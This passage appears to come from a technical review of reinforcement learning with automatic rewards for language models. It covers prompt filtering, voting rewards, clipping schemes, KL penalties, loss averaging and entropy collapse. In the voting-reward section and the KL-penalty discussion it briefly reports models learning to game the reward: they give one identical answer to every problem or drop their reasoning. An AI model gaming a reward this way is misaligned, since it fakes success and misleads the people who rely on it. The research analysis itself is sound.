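Prompt difficulty is therefore a hyperparameter, even though it belongs to the dataset. With 64 prompts per batch and eight answers each, about 63 prompts contribute to the update if the policy solves them half the time. At a success rate of 0.1, about 36 contribute, and at 0.01 only five do. The update then rests on far less evidence, so a learning rate that worked on easier prompts may be too high. Before they could study anything else, Egashira and colleagues had to adjust difficulty by changing the length of their sums until both models started at about 20% accuracy and could reach 90%.

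Developers often filter out prompts that are too easy or too hard. Some measure each prompt's success rate once before training and keep those in a middle range. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, instead discards groups of responses that all received the same reward during training. Replacing the discarded groups keeps the effective batch size constant, but at a success rate of 0.01, filling a batch of 64 would take about 830 prompts.

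Filtering adds settings, such as the range of success rates to keep and the number of answers used to measure them. Eight answers are too few for a strict rule, because a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of producing no correct answer in eight. A filter that drops prompts with no correct answers would therefore lose almost half of the prompts at that success rate. Success rates also change as the policy learns, so a filter tuned for the start of training can be wrong by the end. If a prompt's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the chance that a group of eight answers includes both correct and incorrect ones falls from 99% to about 8%.

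Filters that select prompts by difficulty use the same checker as training, so they can't reliably remove prompts that the checker grades incorrectly. If the reference answer is wrong and the model never produces it, the prompt looks impossible and the filter drops it. But if the model often makes the same mistake, the prompt looks moderately difficult and the filter keeps it.

### Voting instead of an answer key

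Some methods replace the answer key with a vote. The policy answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Voting falls between a fixed check and a learned reward, because the comparison between answers is still exact, as in RLVR, but the target comes from the policy and changes with it.

Rewards based on majority votes can be mostly correct even when most of the majority answers are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority was wrong, most other wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward. Training on majority votes raised a Qwen model's score from 12.9 to 40.2 on a small set of competition problems.

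Longer training can eliminate this advantage. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models from the Qwen and Llama families on 7,500 MATH problems. With voting as the reward, accuracy rose early and then fell sharply. Meanwhile, the number of different final answers per batch fell until the model gave the same answer to unrelated problems. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward because every vote is unanimous, and GRPO can't correct this behavior because a unanimous group produces no update.

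Ye and colleagues avoided the collapse by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so training changed only the reasoning before them. They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on each answer's share of the votes. Across nine benchmarks, their method came within about 0.7 points of training with correct answers on all three models. Ordinary voting came within 0.6 to 2.9 points. However, Ye and colleagues reported the best saved checkpoint for methods that collapsed, so this comparison doesn't show how much performance fell during the collapse.

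Gupta and Joshi report a case where obtaining correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Direct comparisons with human feedback

Lambert and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. They trained with the automatic check alone and with the check plus a reward model's score. On GSM8K, the check alone gave better results, and adding the score made results noisier. This supports leaving out the reward model on that task, but they did not train with the reward model alone, so the experiment doesn't show how stable RLHF would have been in the same setup.

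Their other runs show that settings still need to be chosen carefully when the reward comes from an automatic check. Average scores across their benchmarks dropped significantly when the policy moved too far from its starting point, as also happens with over-optimisation in RLHF. In early tests with the 70-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate could make the KL divergence explode and lower the average score. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. The team released an earlier checkpoint that scored 87.6% on GSM8K but was better balanced overall.

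Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. In single runs, the best validation reward fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These judges predicted test results rather than human preferences, so their errors may differ from those of an RLHF reward model.

Published RLHF and RLVR runs usually differ in task, starting model, KL penalty and length, as well as in reward source. A stable RLVR run on mathematics and an unstable RLHF run on dialogue therefore don't establish that training with automatic checks is more stable. To isolate the effect of the reward source, researchers would have to train the same model on the same prompts under each reward, using several seeds and tuning the hyperparameters separately for each reward.

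Different sources of reward can cause different problems. Game results resemble exact checks because fixed rules decide the score, but many moves may share one result, and in self-play the policy plays against copies of itself.

| | Human feedback through a reward model | Exact checks | Game results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Raters disagree or choose carelessly | Usually low for simple mathematical answers, but wrong reference answers add systematic errors | The rules settle who won, but luck can hide which side played better |
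| Exploitable error | Common once answers differ from those in the comparison data | Rare with careful answer matching, more likely with weak tests or language-model judges | Software bugs and the habits of a particular opponent |
| Density of signal | A graded score for almost every answer | Usually 1 or 0, with no signal when a whole group agrees | Often one result after many moves, though some games award points along the way |
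| Drift during training | The reward model stays fixed but becomes less accurate on new kinds of answers | The rules stay fixed, but fewer groups are mixed as problems become easy, and exploitable errors can spread | The rules stay fixed, but the opponent changes in self-play |
| Number of settings | Many: rater instructions, comparison data, reward-model training, score scaling and KL penalty | Fewer for the score itself, mainly answer extraction and test coverage, plus group size and prompt filtering | Few for the score itself, plus choice of opponent, game length and how to divide credit between moves |

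## How far each update moves the model

Even an exact reward can lead to a bad update. Each update relies on a limited sample of answers from one version of the policy, and that sample becomes a poorer guide as the policy moves away from that version. Six settings limit this movement:

| Setting | Usual values | Too low | Too high | Interacts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.5 to 1 millionth, or about 10 millionths with LoRA | Slow learning | Swings in accuracy, or collapse | Rollout age |
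| Batch size | About 500 to 2,000 answers per update | Noisy updates, lower final accuracy | Slow progress for the computing time | Learning rate, share of answers that hit the length limit |
| Updates per batch | 1 to 8 | More time spent on generation | Later updates use outdated answers | Learning rate, clipping range |
| Clipping range | 0.2 below, 0.2 to 0.28 above | Slow learning or an early plateau | Collapse | Rollout age |
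| KL coefficient | 0 to 0.01 | Drift from the starting model | Little improvement | Answer length, group size |
| Rollout age | Up to 8 updates | Idle processors | Updates that suit an earlier policy | Learning rate, clipping range |

A poor hyperparameter value may slow a run, lower the accuracy it eventually reaches, or make it collapse. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) separates speed from final accuracy by fitting a curve to each run's accuracy as computing time grows. Collapse is harder to rule out, because an unstable run can improve for a long time before it fails.

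### Learning rate and rollout age

RL on language models uses very low learning rates. Khatri and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised training but 5 × 10⁻⁷ for RL.

A learning rate that is somewhat too high may only make training less stable, but a much higher one can end the run. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO at a rate of 1 millionth and at a higher rate, which improved accuracy faster but with larger swings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, gives 0.5 to 1 millionth as the safe range for a 14-billion-parameter model and reports that 10 millionths makes small models collapse, with entropy failing at step 30.

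The highest safe learning rate also depends on how old the rollouts are. When the software splits one large batch of answers into several updates, the last update uses answers from a policy several updates old. Asynchronous training also uses answers from an earlier version of the policy, because some processors generate answers while others update the model. This avoids waiting for the longest answer in each batch.

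Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates answers. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH problems. Both sizes gave the same results, shown here as the update at which training collapsed:

| Updates between refreshes | Rate of 1 millionth | 0.5 millionths | 0.2 millionths | 0.1 millionths |
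|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The learning rate in millionths, multiplied by the refresh interval, predicts which runs collapse. Every run with a product of 1.6 or less was stable, and every run with a product of 3.2 or more collapsed. Among unstable runs, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate.

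Song and colleagues explain this by how far the policy moves from the version that generated the answers. This distance grows with the learning rate and the number of updates since the last refresh, and the error in each update can grow in proportion to it. If the error also pushes the policy further in the same direction, the drift sustains itself at a speed set mainly by the learning rate. They prove a limit on the size of the error but only assume that it reinforces the drift.

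Lowering the learning rate can prevent a collapse or only delay it. With 32 updates between refreshes, a rate of 1e-7 delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a 300-update test would have looked stable. At 8e-8, the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable for about 1,400 updates.

The collapse times are approximate because Song and colleagues recorded collapse only at a refresh. A model with a time of 32 in the bottom row could have collapsed at any point in the first 32 updates. They ran most settings with only one seed, although three seeds of the larger Llama model gave identical collapse times in the bottom row. Qwen3-8B, tested with 16 updates between refreshes, collapsed at the same three learning rates as Llama but took twice as long.

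The threshold doesn't carry over to every setup. Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5 millionths with rollouts up to eight updates old, which gives a product of 4. In the Llama experiments, a product of 4 made training collapse after 64 updates, yet Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates. Their recipe used a different loss and higher numerical precision, among other changes, so we can't tell from this comparison why the results differed. The general advice to lower the learning rate when rollouts get older is more likely to hold.

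The clipping range also affects how old rollouts can be. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, generated enough rollouts for 1,024 updates at a time, instead of the usual four or so. When they clipped ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off at a lower accuracy, because clipping excluded more and more tokens as the policy moved away from the old rollouts. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

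Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. Training kept making these answers less likely until some token had less than a ten-thousandth of its original probability. The policy would then almost never write the text up to that token, but the tokens after it could still receive large updates. Excluding only the extremely unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but excluding the other tokens after them did. The final method drops any answer that contains such an unlikely token. It matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and reduced training time by about a third on average.

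### Batch size

A larger batch averages over more sampled answers, which makes each update less noisy and may allow a higher learning rate. But the same total number of answers then provides fewer updates.

In Khatri and colleagues' runs, increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the estimated final accuracy on held-out problems from 61% to 64.5%. With the larger batch, training needed about four times as much computing time to achieve half of its total improvement. The 3.5-point gain is only somewhat larger than the 2-point margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. A batch size of 512 gave 60.5%, which is within that margin of the result for 768. Small batches looked better early in training, so a short comparison would have favoured the wrong setting.

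Answers that hit the length limit effectively shrink the batch. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers hit the limit. At 2,048, the share sometimes approached 7%, but training stayed stable, which they attribute to the large number of complete answers that remained. With the total batch size fixed, using anywhere from 8 to 32 answers per prompt hardly changed the results.

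### Why clipping treats rare and common tokens differently

Clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. The same ratio can represent a tiny or a very large change in what the policy writes:

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Within limits of 0.8 and 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.001 | no |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.09 | yes |
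| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | yes |

The change from 0.90 to 0.99 moves 90 times as much probability as the change from 0.001 to 0.002, but only the smaller change exceeds the clipping limit. The last two rows are examples from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

Qi and colleagues argue that training should instead limit the total variation divergence, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If $\mu$ is the policy that sampled the answers, this is

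$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)\right| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[\,\left|\rho(a) - 1\right|\,\right],$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the ratio for token $a$. PPO checks the ratio only for the token it happened to sample, which gives a very noisy estimate of the average on the right.

Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base support the claim that clipping rare tokens slows learning. Most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15 when the policy sampled them. When Qi and colleagues removed both the upper and lower clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster. This worked better than removing only the upper limit, which helped little, or only the lower limit, which made reward rise quickly at first and then fall.

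They also argue that clipping blocks updates to tokens that matter for reasoning. Their evidence is that numbers, mathematical symbols and words like "Wait" and "Since" were among the most frequently clipped tokens. This evidence is weaker because the lists also include "the" and commas, and aren't adjusted for how often each token appears. Common mathematical tokens would therefore rank highly even if clipping affected all tokens equally.

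### Five ways to limit an update

GRPO clips each token's ratio as PPO does, usually with $\epsilon = 0.2$ in both directions. DAPO sets the lower and upper limits separately. If $\hat A$ is the answer's advantage, each token contributes

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A\right),$$

typically with $\epsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$ and $\epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$. This lets rare tokens become common sooner. If a token's probability rose exactly to the upper limit with every batch, a tenfold increase would take 13 batches under GRPO's limit and 10 under DAPO's.

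Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips $s$ the way GRPO clips $\rho_t$, but needs much tighter limits. Khatri and colleagues write the ratio without the $|y|$-th root, but such tight limits only make sense with it. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, an upper limit of 1.0003 allows the whole answer's probability to rise by a factor of 1.35. A limit of 1.2 would allow a factor of about 10⁷⁹, which is effectively no limit. *What Broke & Why* recommends a clipping range of about 0.0003 and reports that GRPO's usual 0.2 causes an immediate numerical failure in GSPO.

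CISPO keeps every token in the update but caps its weight. Each token contributes

$$\operatorname{sg}\left(\min(\rho_t,\,\epsilon_{\max})\right)\hat A\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ means that the optimiser treats the weight as a fixed number. With $\epsilon_{\max} = 5$, a token whose probability has already risen tenfold still receives an update, with a weight of 5 instead of 10. GRPO would stop raising its probability.

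Qi and colleagues' own method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), limits the change in probability directly. Each token contributes $M_t \rho_t \hat A$, where $M_t$ is normally 1. It becomes 0 when the update would push the ratio further from 1 and

$$\left|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)\right| > \delta.$$

The divergence estimate uses only the sampled token's probability, because computing the full divergence over the vocabulary would take too much memory. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

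With $\delta = 0.15$, DPPO blocks further movement after a probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, but not after one rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. However, most of the large experiments with this form used $\delta = 0.2$, which would also allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, the example Qi and colleagues use to illustrate the weakness of ratio clipping. Another form of DPPO limits the KL divergence to 0.05 instead of limiting the difference in probability. It would block further movement after the same fall, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.18.

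### Measured sensitivity to the limit

Even at very low learning rates, training still needs a limit on how far each update moves the model. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should eventually get nearly all of them right. DPPO did, but CISPO and a policy gradient with no limit both collapsed.

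A small fraction of the updates caused the collapse. The researchers took the unlimited policy gradient and blocked updates only for tokens in negative-advantage answers whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This kept training stable, though it blocked no more than 0.5% of updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training still collapsed. Tian and colleagues also traced collapse to negative-advantage answers, but in their runs the harmful updates came after a token that had become extremely unlikely. Both results suggest that updates that make answers less likely need particular care.

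Khatri and colleagues found that, with DAPO's loss, raising the upper limit increased the estimated final accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. They found this striking because most settings they tested changed mainly the speed of learning. They chose 0.26, a little below DAPO's published value. But they extrapolated the accuracy estimates from short runs, because their original setup became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and the version with 0.26 stayed stable only until about 5,000.

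CISPO was much less sensitive, with no significant difference in performance between caps of 4, 5 and 8. Part of the reason may be that few tokens reach a ratio of 4, so the cap seldom has any effect. GSPO's limit also needed little tuning once it had the right order of magnitude. Upper limits of 0.004 and 0.005 gave similar results, while limits on the scale of 0.0001, as in the original GSPO paper, worked less well. The best values were more than ten times the 0.0003 recommended in *What Broke & Why*, so even the order of magnitude may need tuning for each setup.

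A method can tolerate different limits and still be unstable. Khatri and colleagues had several GSPO runs diverge partway through. When they restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered, but the larger Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, did not. They found no bug that could explain the failures. They recommend CISPO, but DAPO's loss reached similar accuracy in their final recipe, only more slowly. DAPO's disadvantage therefore depends partly on the other settings.

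DPPO also tolerated changes to its limit in a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, another mixture-of-experts model. Performance was similar with probability limits of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and KL limits of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 all worked well. GRPO's results varied more with its upper limit, and every version of DPPO outperformed it. The ranges tested were fairly narrow, spanning at most a factor of three. The comparison shows that DPPO doesn't need a precisely tuned limit on this task, but it consists of learning curves and doesn't measure how often training fails across many seeds.

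The two teams got different results with CISPO. Qi and colleagues saw it collapse suddenly on the same Qwen model, whereas Khatri and colleagues trained both of their main models with it for over 7,000 steps. One plausible reason is that Khatri and colleagues used higher precision in the model's last layer, which reduces numerical differences between the sampling and training software. Those differences distort the ratios even before the policy changes. This explanation is still a guess, because the models and training data also differed.

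### Whether RLVR needs a KL penalty

Even if clipping keeps each update small, the changes can add up over thousands of updates, and the KL penalty limits this drift. The case for the penalty is weaker in RLVR because an exact automatic check, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable on unfamiliar answers.

Training recipes differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *What Broke & Why* recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.001 to prevent drift. ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, used a KL penalty along with other measures for stability. DAPO leaves the penalty out, as did Khatri and colleagues in their 7,400-step run. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero, with a typical learning rate of 1 millionth and a clipping range of 0.2.

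Lian tested several KL penalty coefficients with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. Values of 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the best accuracy, and lower values did not improve it further. A coefficient of 0.04, which DeepSeekMath used for a 7-billion-parameter model, reduced accuracy significantly.

Weaker penalties also led to shorter answers that still earned the reward, including some with no reasoning. When Lian used DAPO with only two answers per prompt, removing the penalty led to poor performance and large gradients. A penalty may therefore help most when small groups make the advantages noisy. But these results come from one small model trained on one narrow task.

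Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a policy has moved by an average KL divergence of 0.01 per token. The total is 1 over an answer of 100 tokens and 100 over an answer of 10,000. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 for the short answer and 1 for the long one, as large as the reward for a correct answer. A coefficient that works for short Countdown answers could therefore prevent a model from learning on long reasoning problems.

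The 7,400-step run is good evidence that RLVR can remain stable without a KL penalty. It is weaker evidence that the penalty has no value, because the team did not repeat the run with the penalty. The drop in Lambert and colleagues' average benchmark scores suggests that the penalty might still protect abilities that the training problems don't test.

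## Which answers and tokens the update weights

Clipping and the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. The loss formula also determines how much each prompt, answer and token contributes to that movement, and a small change to the formula can alter their relative weights.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

When GRPO computes advantages, subtracting the group's mean reward mainly reduces noise, but dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The standard deviation is small for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, so dividing by it enlarges their updates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

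For a prompt with success rate $p$ and a large group, the average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is $2p(1-p)$ before dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ after. The division raises the weight of a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 from 4% to 20% of the weight of one with a success rate of 0.5. The average advantage is largest for half-solved prompts with or without the division. *What Broke & Why* describes very easy and very hard prompts as having larger advantages than half-solved ones, which is true of the rare answer in a group, such as the one success in eight that earns +2.65, but not of the average.

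Extra weight on hard prompts isn't obviously harmful, since the model may learn the most from them, but their updates depend on one or two lucky answers or on one mistake by the checker. Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, doesn't divide by each prompt's own standard deviation. Other teams divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which scales every prompt by the same amount.

Khatri and colleagues compared all three options on their 8-billion-parameter model and found similar performance. They chose the batch version, which was marginally better. When they put GRPO's version back into their final recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, the estimated final accuracy changed by no more than their 2-point margin of error.

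The choice can matter more when the reward has several parts. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, but four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.005, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, as if only the short answers had been correct. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.005. *EFRame* (2025) warns that side rewards can dominate the update in this way, and uses rewards of 0 and 1 whenever possible. *DLER* (2025), which trains models to reason in fewer tokens, reports better accuracy after switching from group to batch normalisation. Khatri and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their comparison could not have revealed this problem.

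### Averaging within an answer

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before it averages across answers. This divides each token's weight by the length of the answer, whereas the policy gradient itself just adds up the tokens' contributions. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and reinforces short correct answers more per token than long ones.

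The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by answer length may explain part of this growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Under both methods, answers lengthened while the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept lengthening after the reward's growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of reasoning performance. The experiment removed both divisions at once, but the division by length is the more obvious cause of the difference in length.

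Wrong answers also seem to make outputs longer in other training methods. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a form of supervised training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than a version trained only on correct ones. The effect on accuracy looks smaller. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends under GRPO and under Liu and colleagues' corrected version.

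Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source PPO programs, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only rescales the loss. Switching from GRPO to one of these programs would therefore not remove the bias. Engstrom and colleagues found similar implementation details in PPO programs for simulated robots.

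*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the method of that name, averages the loss over all the tokens in a prompt's group of answers, so long answers count for more. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University found that GRPO's averaging failed to discourage gibberish and repetition in very long answers, and that entropy and length rose unhealthily. With the new averaging, their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42 instead of 41 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, though they valued the change more for stability than for the extra point.

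Khatri and colleagues tested three ways of averaging the loss. DAPO's method gave the highest estimated final accuracy in short runs, but GRPO's did about as well in the final recipe. Khatri and colleagues also forced overlong reasoning to stop, so the length bias may have had little effect.

### How entropy collapses

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

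A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy normally falls during RL, since a policy that has learned the right answer should give it a fairly high probability. Researchers call it entropy collapse when entropy falls so far or so early that the policy stops sampling alternatives.

Suppose a policy starts 80% of its solutions to one type of problem with method A and 20% with method B, and A currently has a slightly higher success rate.

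1. Answers that use A earn positive advantages more often, so the tokens that introduce A become more probable.
2. The policy samples B less. At first, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one attempt with B. When A reaches 95%, only 34% do, and at 99% only 8% do.
3. B gets fewer chances to improve, even if it would have been the better method for harder problems.
4. The answers in a group become more alike, so more groups are entirely right or entirely wrong and contribute nothing to the update.

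*DAPO* reports this pattern in its early runs. Entropy dropped quickly, the answers in some groups were nearly identical, and the share of prompts that the policy solved every time kept growing. *PEAR* (2025) cites work by Cui and colleagues (2025) that traces the fall in entropy to updates on tokens with both high probability and high advantage. Collapse may also worsen calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models' confidence matched their accuracy less well in runs with more severe collapse.

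*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that entropy depends on clipping as well as on the reward. The upper clipping limit stops some tokens in rewarded answers from becoming more probable, which lowers entropy. The lower limit stops some tokens in penalised answers from becoming less probable, which raises it. Developers can therefore raise or lower entropy by adjusting the two limits.

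With DAPO's higher upper limit, entropy stayed higher and the AIME score rose from 36 to 38. Replacing groups whose answers all received the same reward raised the score more, from 42 to 50. DAPO added its changes one at a time, in a single order, so each gain may depend on the changes already in place. The two-point gain also amounts to less than one AIME problem. DAPO sampled 32 answers to each problem, which reduces evaluation noise but doesn't show how much the score would change with a new training seed.

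Another remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, but *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls the bonus's coefficient "notoriously brittle" to tune. The same paper tested a version that switches the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target. This version helped prevent collapse, as did DAPO's wider limit, but the target was also a sensitive hyperparameter.

### Entropy as a guide to performance

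Cui and colleagues propose that entropy should help predict how well a run will do, which makes sense if losing entropy means losing exploration, but Khatri and colleagues found a clear exception. Their runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at every step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on outside benchmarks throughout. This advantage isn't surprising, since the larger batch had used more answers by any given step, but it couldn't be seen from the entropy curves alone.

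*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ranking the methods by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by entropy. Near-zero entropy doesn't mean that a run has failed, since GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training but still scored 71.0% on MATH-500 with the larger model. The best score on that test was 77.2%, from DAPO.

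High entropy can be just as misleading, because it doesn't distinguish between several correct methods and many different mistakes. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose counting only correct answers:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They added this quantity to GRPO's objective as a bonus. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks improved for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the trained models used more distinct strategies on problems that both methods could solve. The bonus also depends on how much probability the policy gives to correct answers, so some of the gain may come from a stronger reward for being right.

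### Rewarding and penalising rare tokens

An update to one token must change the probabilities of the others, since they always add up to 1. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, work out where the probability goes. Suppose the policy sampled token $s$, the answer has advantage $A$, and the step size is $\eta$. Every other token $i$ then changes by about

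$$\Delta p_i = \eta A\, p_i\,(C - p_s - p_i), \qquad C = \sum_j p_j^2.$$

Here $C$ is the average probability of the tokens that the policy samples, and it separates likely tokens from unlikely ones. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $C$ is 0.46, so only the first counts as likely. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an advantage of +1 or −1, the formula gives:

| Update | New probabilities | Entropy | Result of training on such updates alone |
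|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the first token | 0.616, 0.287, 0.098 | falls | Stable, but levels off early |
| Reward the third token | 0.586, 0.302, 0.113 | rises | Collapses into random text |
| Penalise the first token | 0.584, 0.313, 0.102 | rises | Collapses into random text |
| Penalise the third token | 0.614, 0.298, 0.087 | falls | Improves, then collapses into repetitive text |

The bottom row shows how penalising an unlikely token can do damage. The first token gains all the probability that the third loses, plus a little of the second's, because the update raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. This helps if the rare token was a mistake. Repeated over many wrong answers, however, it concentrates the policy's probability on the tokens that were already most likely, even if those were also wrong.

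The last column comes from experiments in which YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems using one type of update at a time. Entropy moved in the predicted direction each time. On Qwen3-4B, penalising unlikely tokens did not cause an immediate collapse, possibly because that model started with lower entropy.

Among larger subsets of the updates, training only on penalties was fast at first but later collapsed, while training only on rewarded answers did about as well as DAPO. These combinations matter more in practice than the four types in isolation, because a normal run mixes updates that raise entropy with updates that lower it.

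The formula treats the probabilities at one position in the text as if the optimiser could adjust them independently, but a real update changes weights that affect every position. Its prediction of whether entropy will rise or fall is also certain only for unlikely tokens and the single most likely one, though exceptions among other likely tokens seem to be rare.

The group presents its analysis as an alternative to mismatch explanations, in which runs collapse because the policy has drifted from the version that generated the answers, or because the sampling and training software compute different probabilities. When YSS and colleagues clipped penalties more strictly in a SmolLM3 run, entropy stayed high and training still collapsed, though stricter clipping should have helped if drift were the whole problem. This fits Park and colleagues' result, since strict clipping mostly blocks penalties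 on rare tokens, and those penalties would have lowered entropy.

The experiment is good evidence that distance from the old policy doesn't predict stability by itself. It doesn't show that mismatch is harmless, because YSS and colleagues never varied the mismatch while holding everything else fixed. Song and colleagues varied the age of the rollouts and found that it helped determine which runs collapsed. The two explanations may also partly describe the same updates. Qi and colleagues prevented a collapse by blocking further penalties on tokens whose probability had already dropped by at least 0.5. Those tokens must have been likely when the policy sampled them, and penalising likely tokens was one of the two quickest ways to cause a collapse in the SmolLM3 experiments.

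YSS and colleagues used their analysis to design winner advantage policy optimization (WAPO), which updates the weights using only answers that score above their group's average. They compared it with DAPO, GRPO and GSPO on three models and four datasets, two of mathematics problems and two of questions that require a search tool. DAPO collapsed in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, GRPO in one, and GSPO and WAPO in none. WAPO did best on most of the search tasks, but on the harder mathematics dataset it scored 62.0% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 65.2% for GSPO.

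The DAPO runs, half of which failed, used an upper clipping setting of 9 instead of the usual 0.28. The researchers say they tuned each method for strong performance, so the result applies to DAPO with very loose clipping and not to the published recipe. The models also had only 3 to 4 billion parameters and were trained with LoRA. GSPO kept its penalties and never collapsed, so removing penalties isn't the only way to keep training stable.

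Removing incorrect answers also makes it more important how the loss is averaged. An earlier method, RAFT++, learns only from correct answers and averages the loss within each one, which favours short answers. Late in training, its output often shrank to little more than a final answer. WAPO avoids favouring short answers by dividing the loss by a fixed maximum length instead.

### Answers that reach the length limit

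Training software cuts off any answer that reaches a set number of tokens. A truncated answer usually has no final result to check, so it counts as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. *DAPO* found that leaving truncated answers out of the update made training much more stable and raised the AIME score from 30 to 36.

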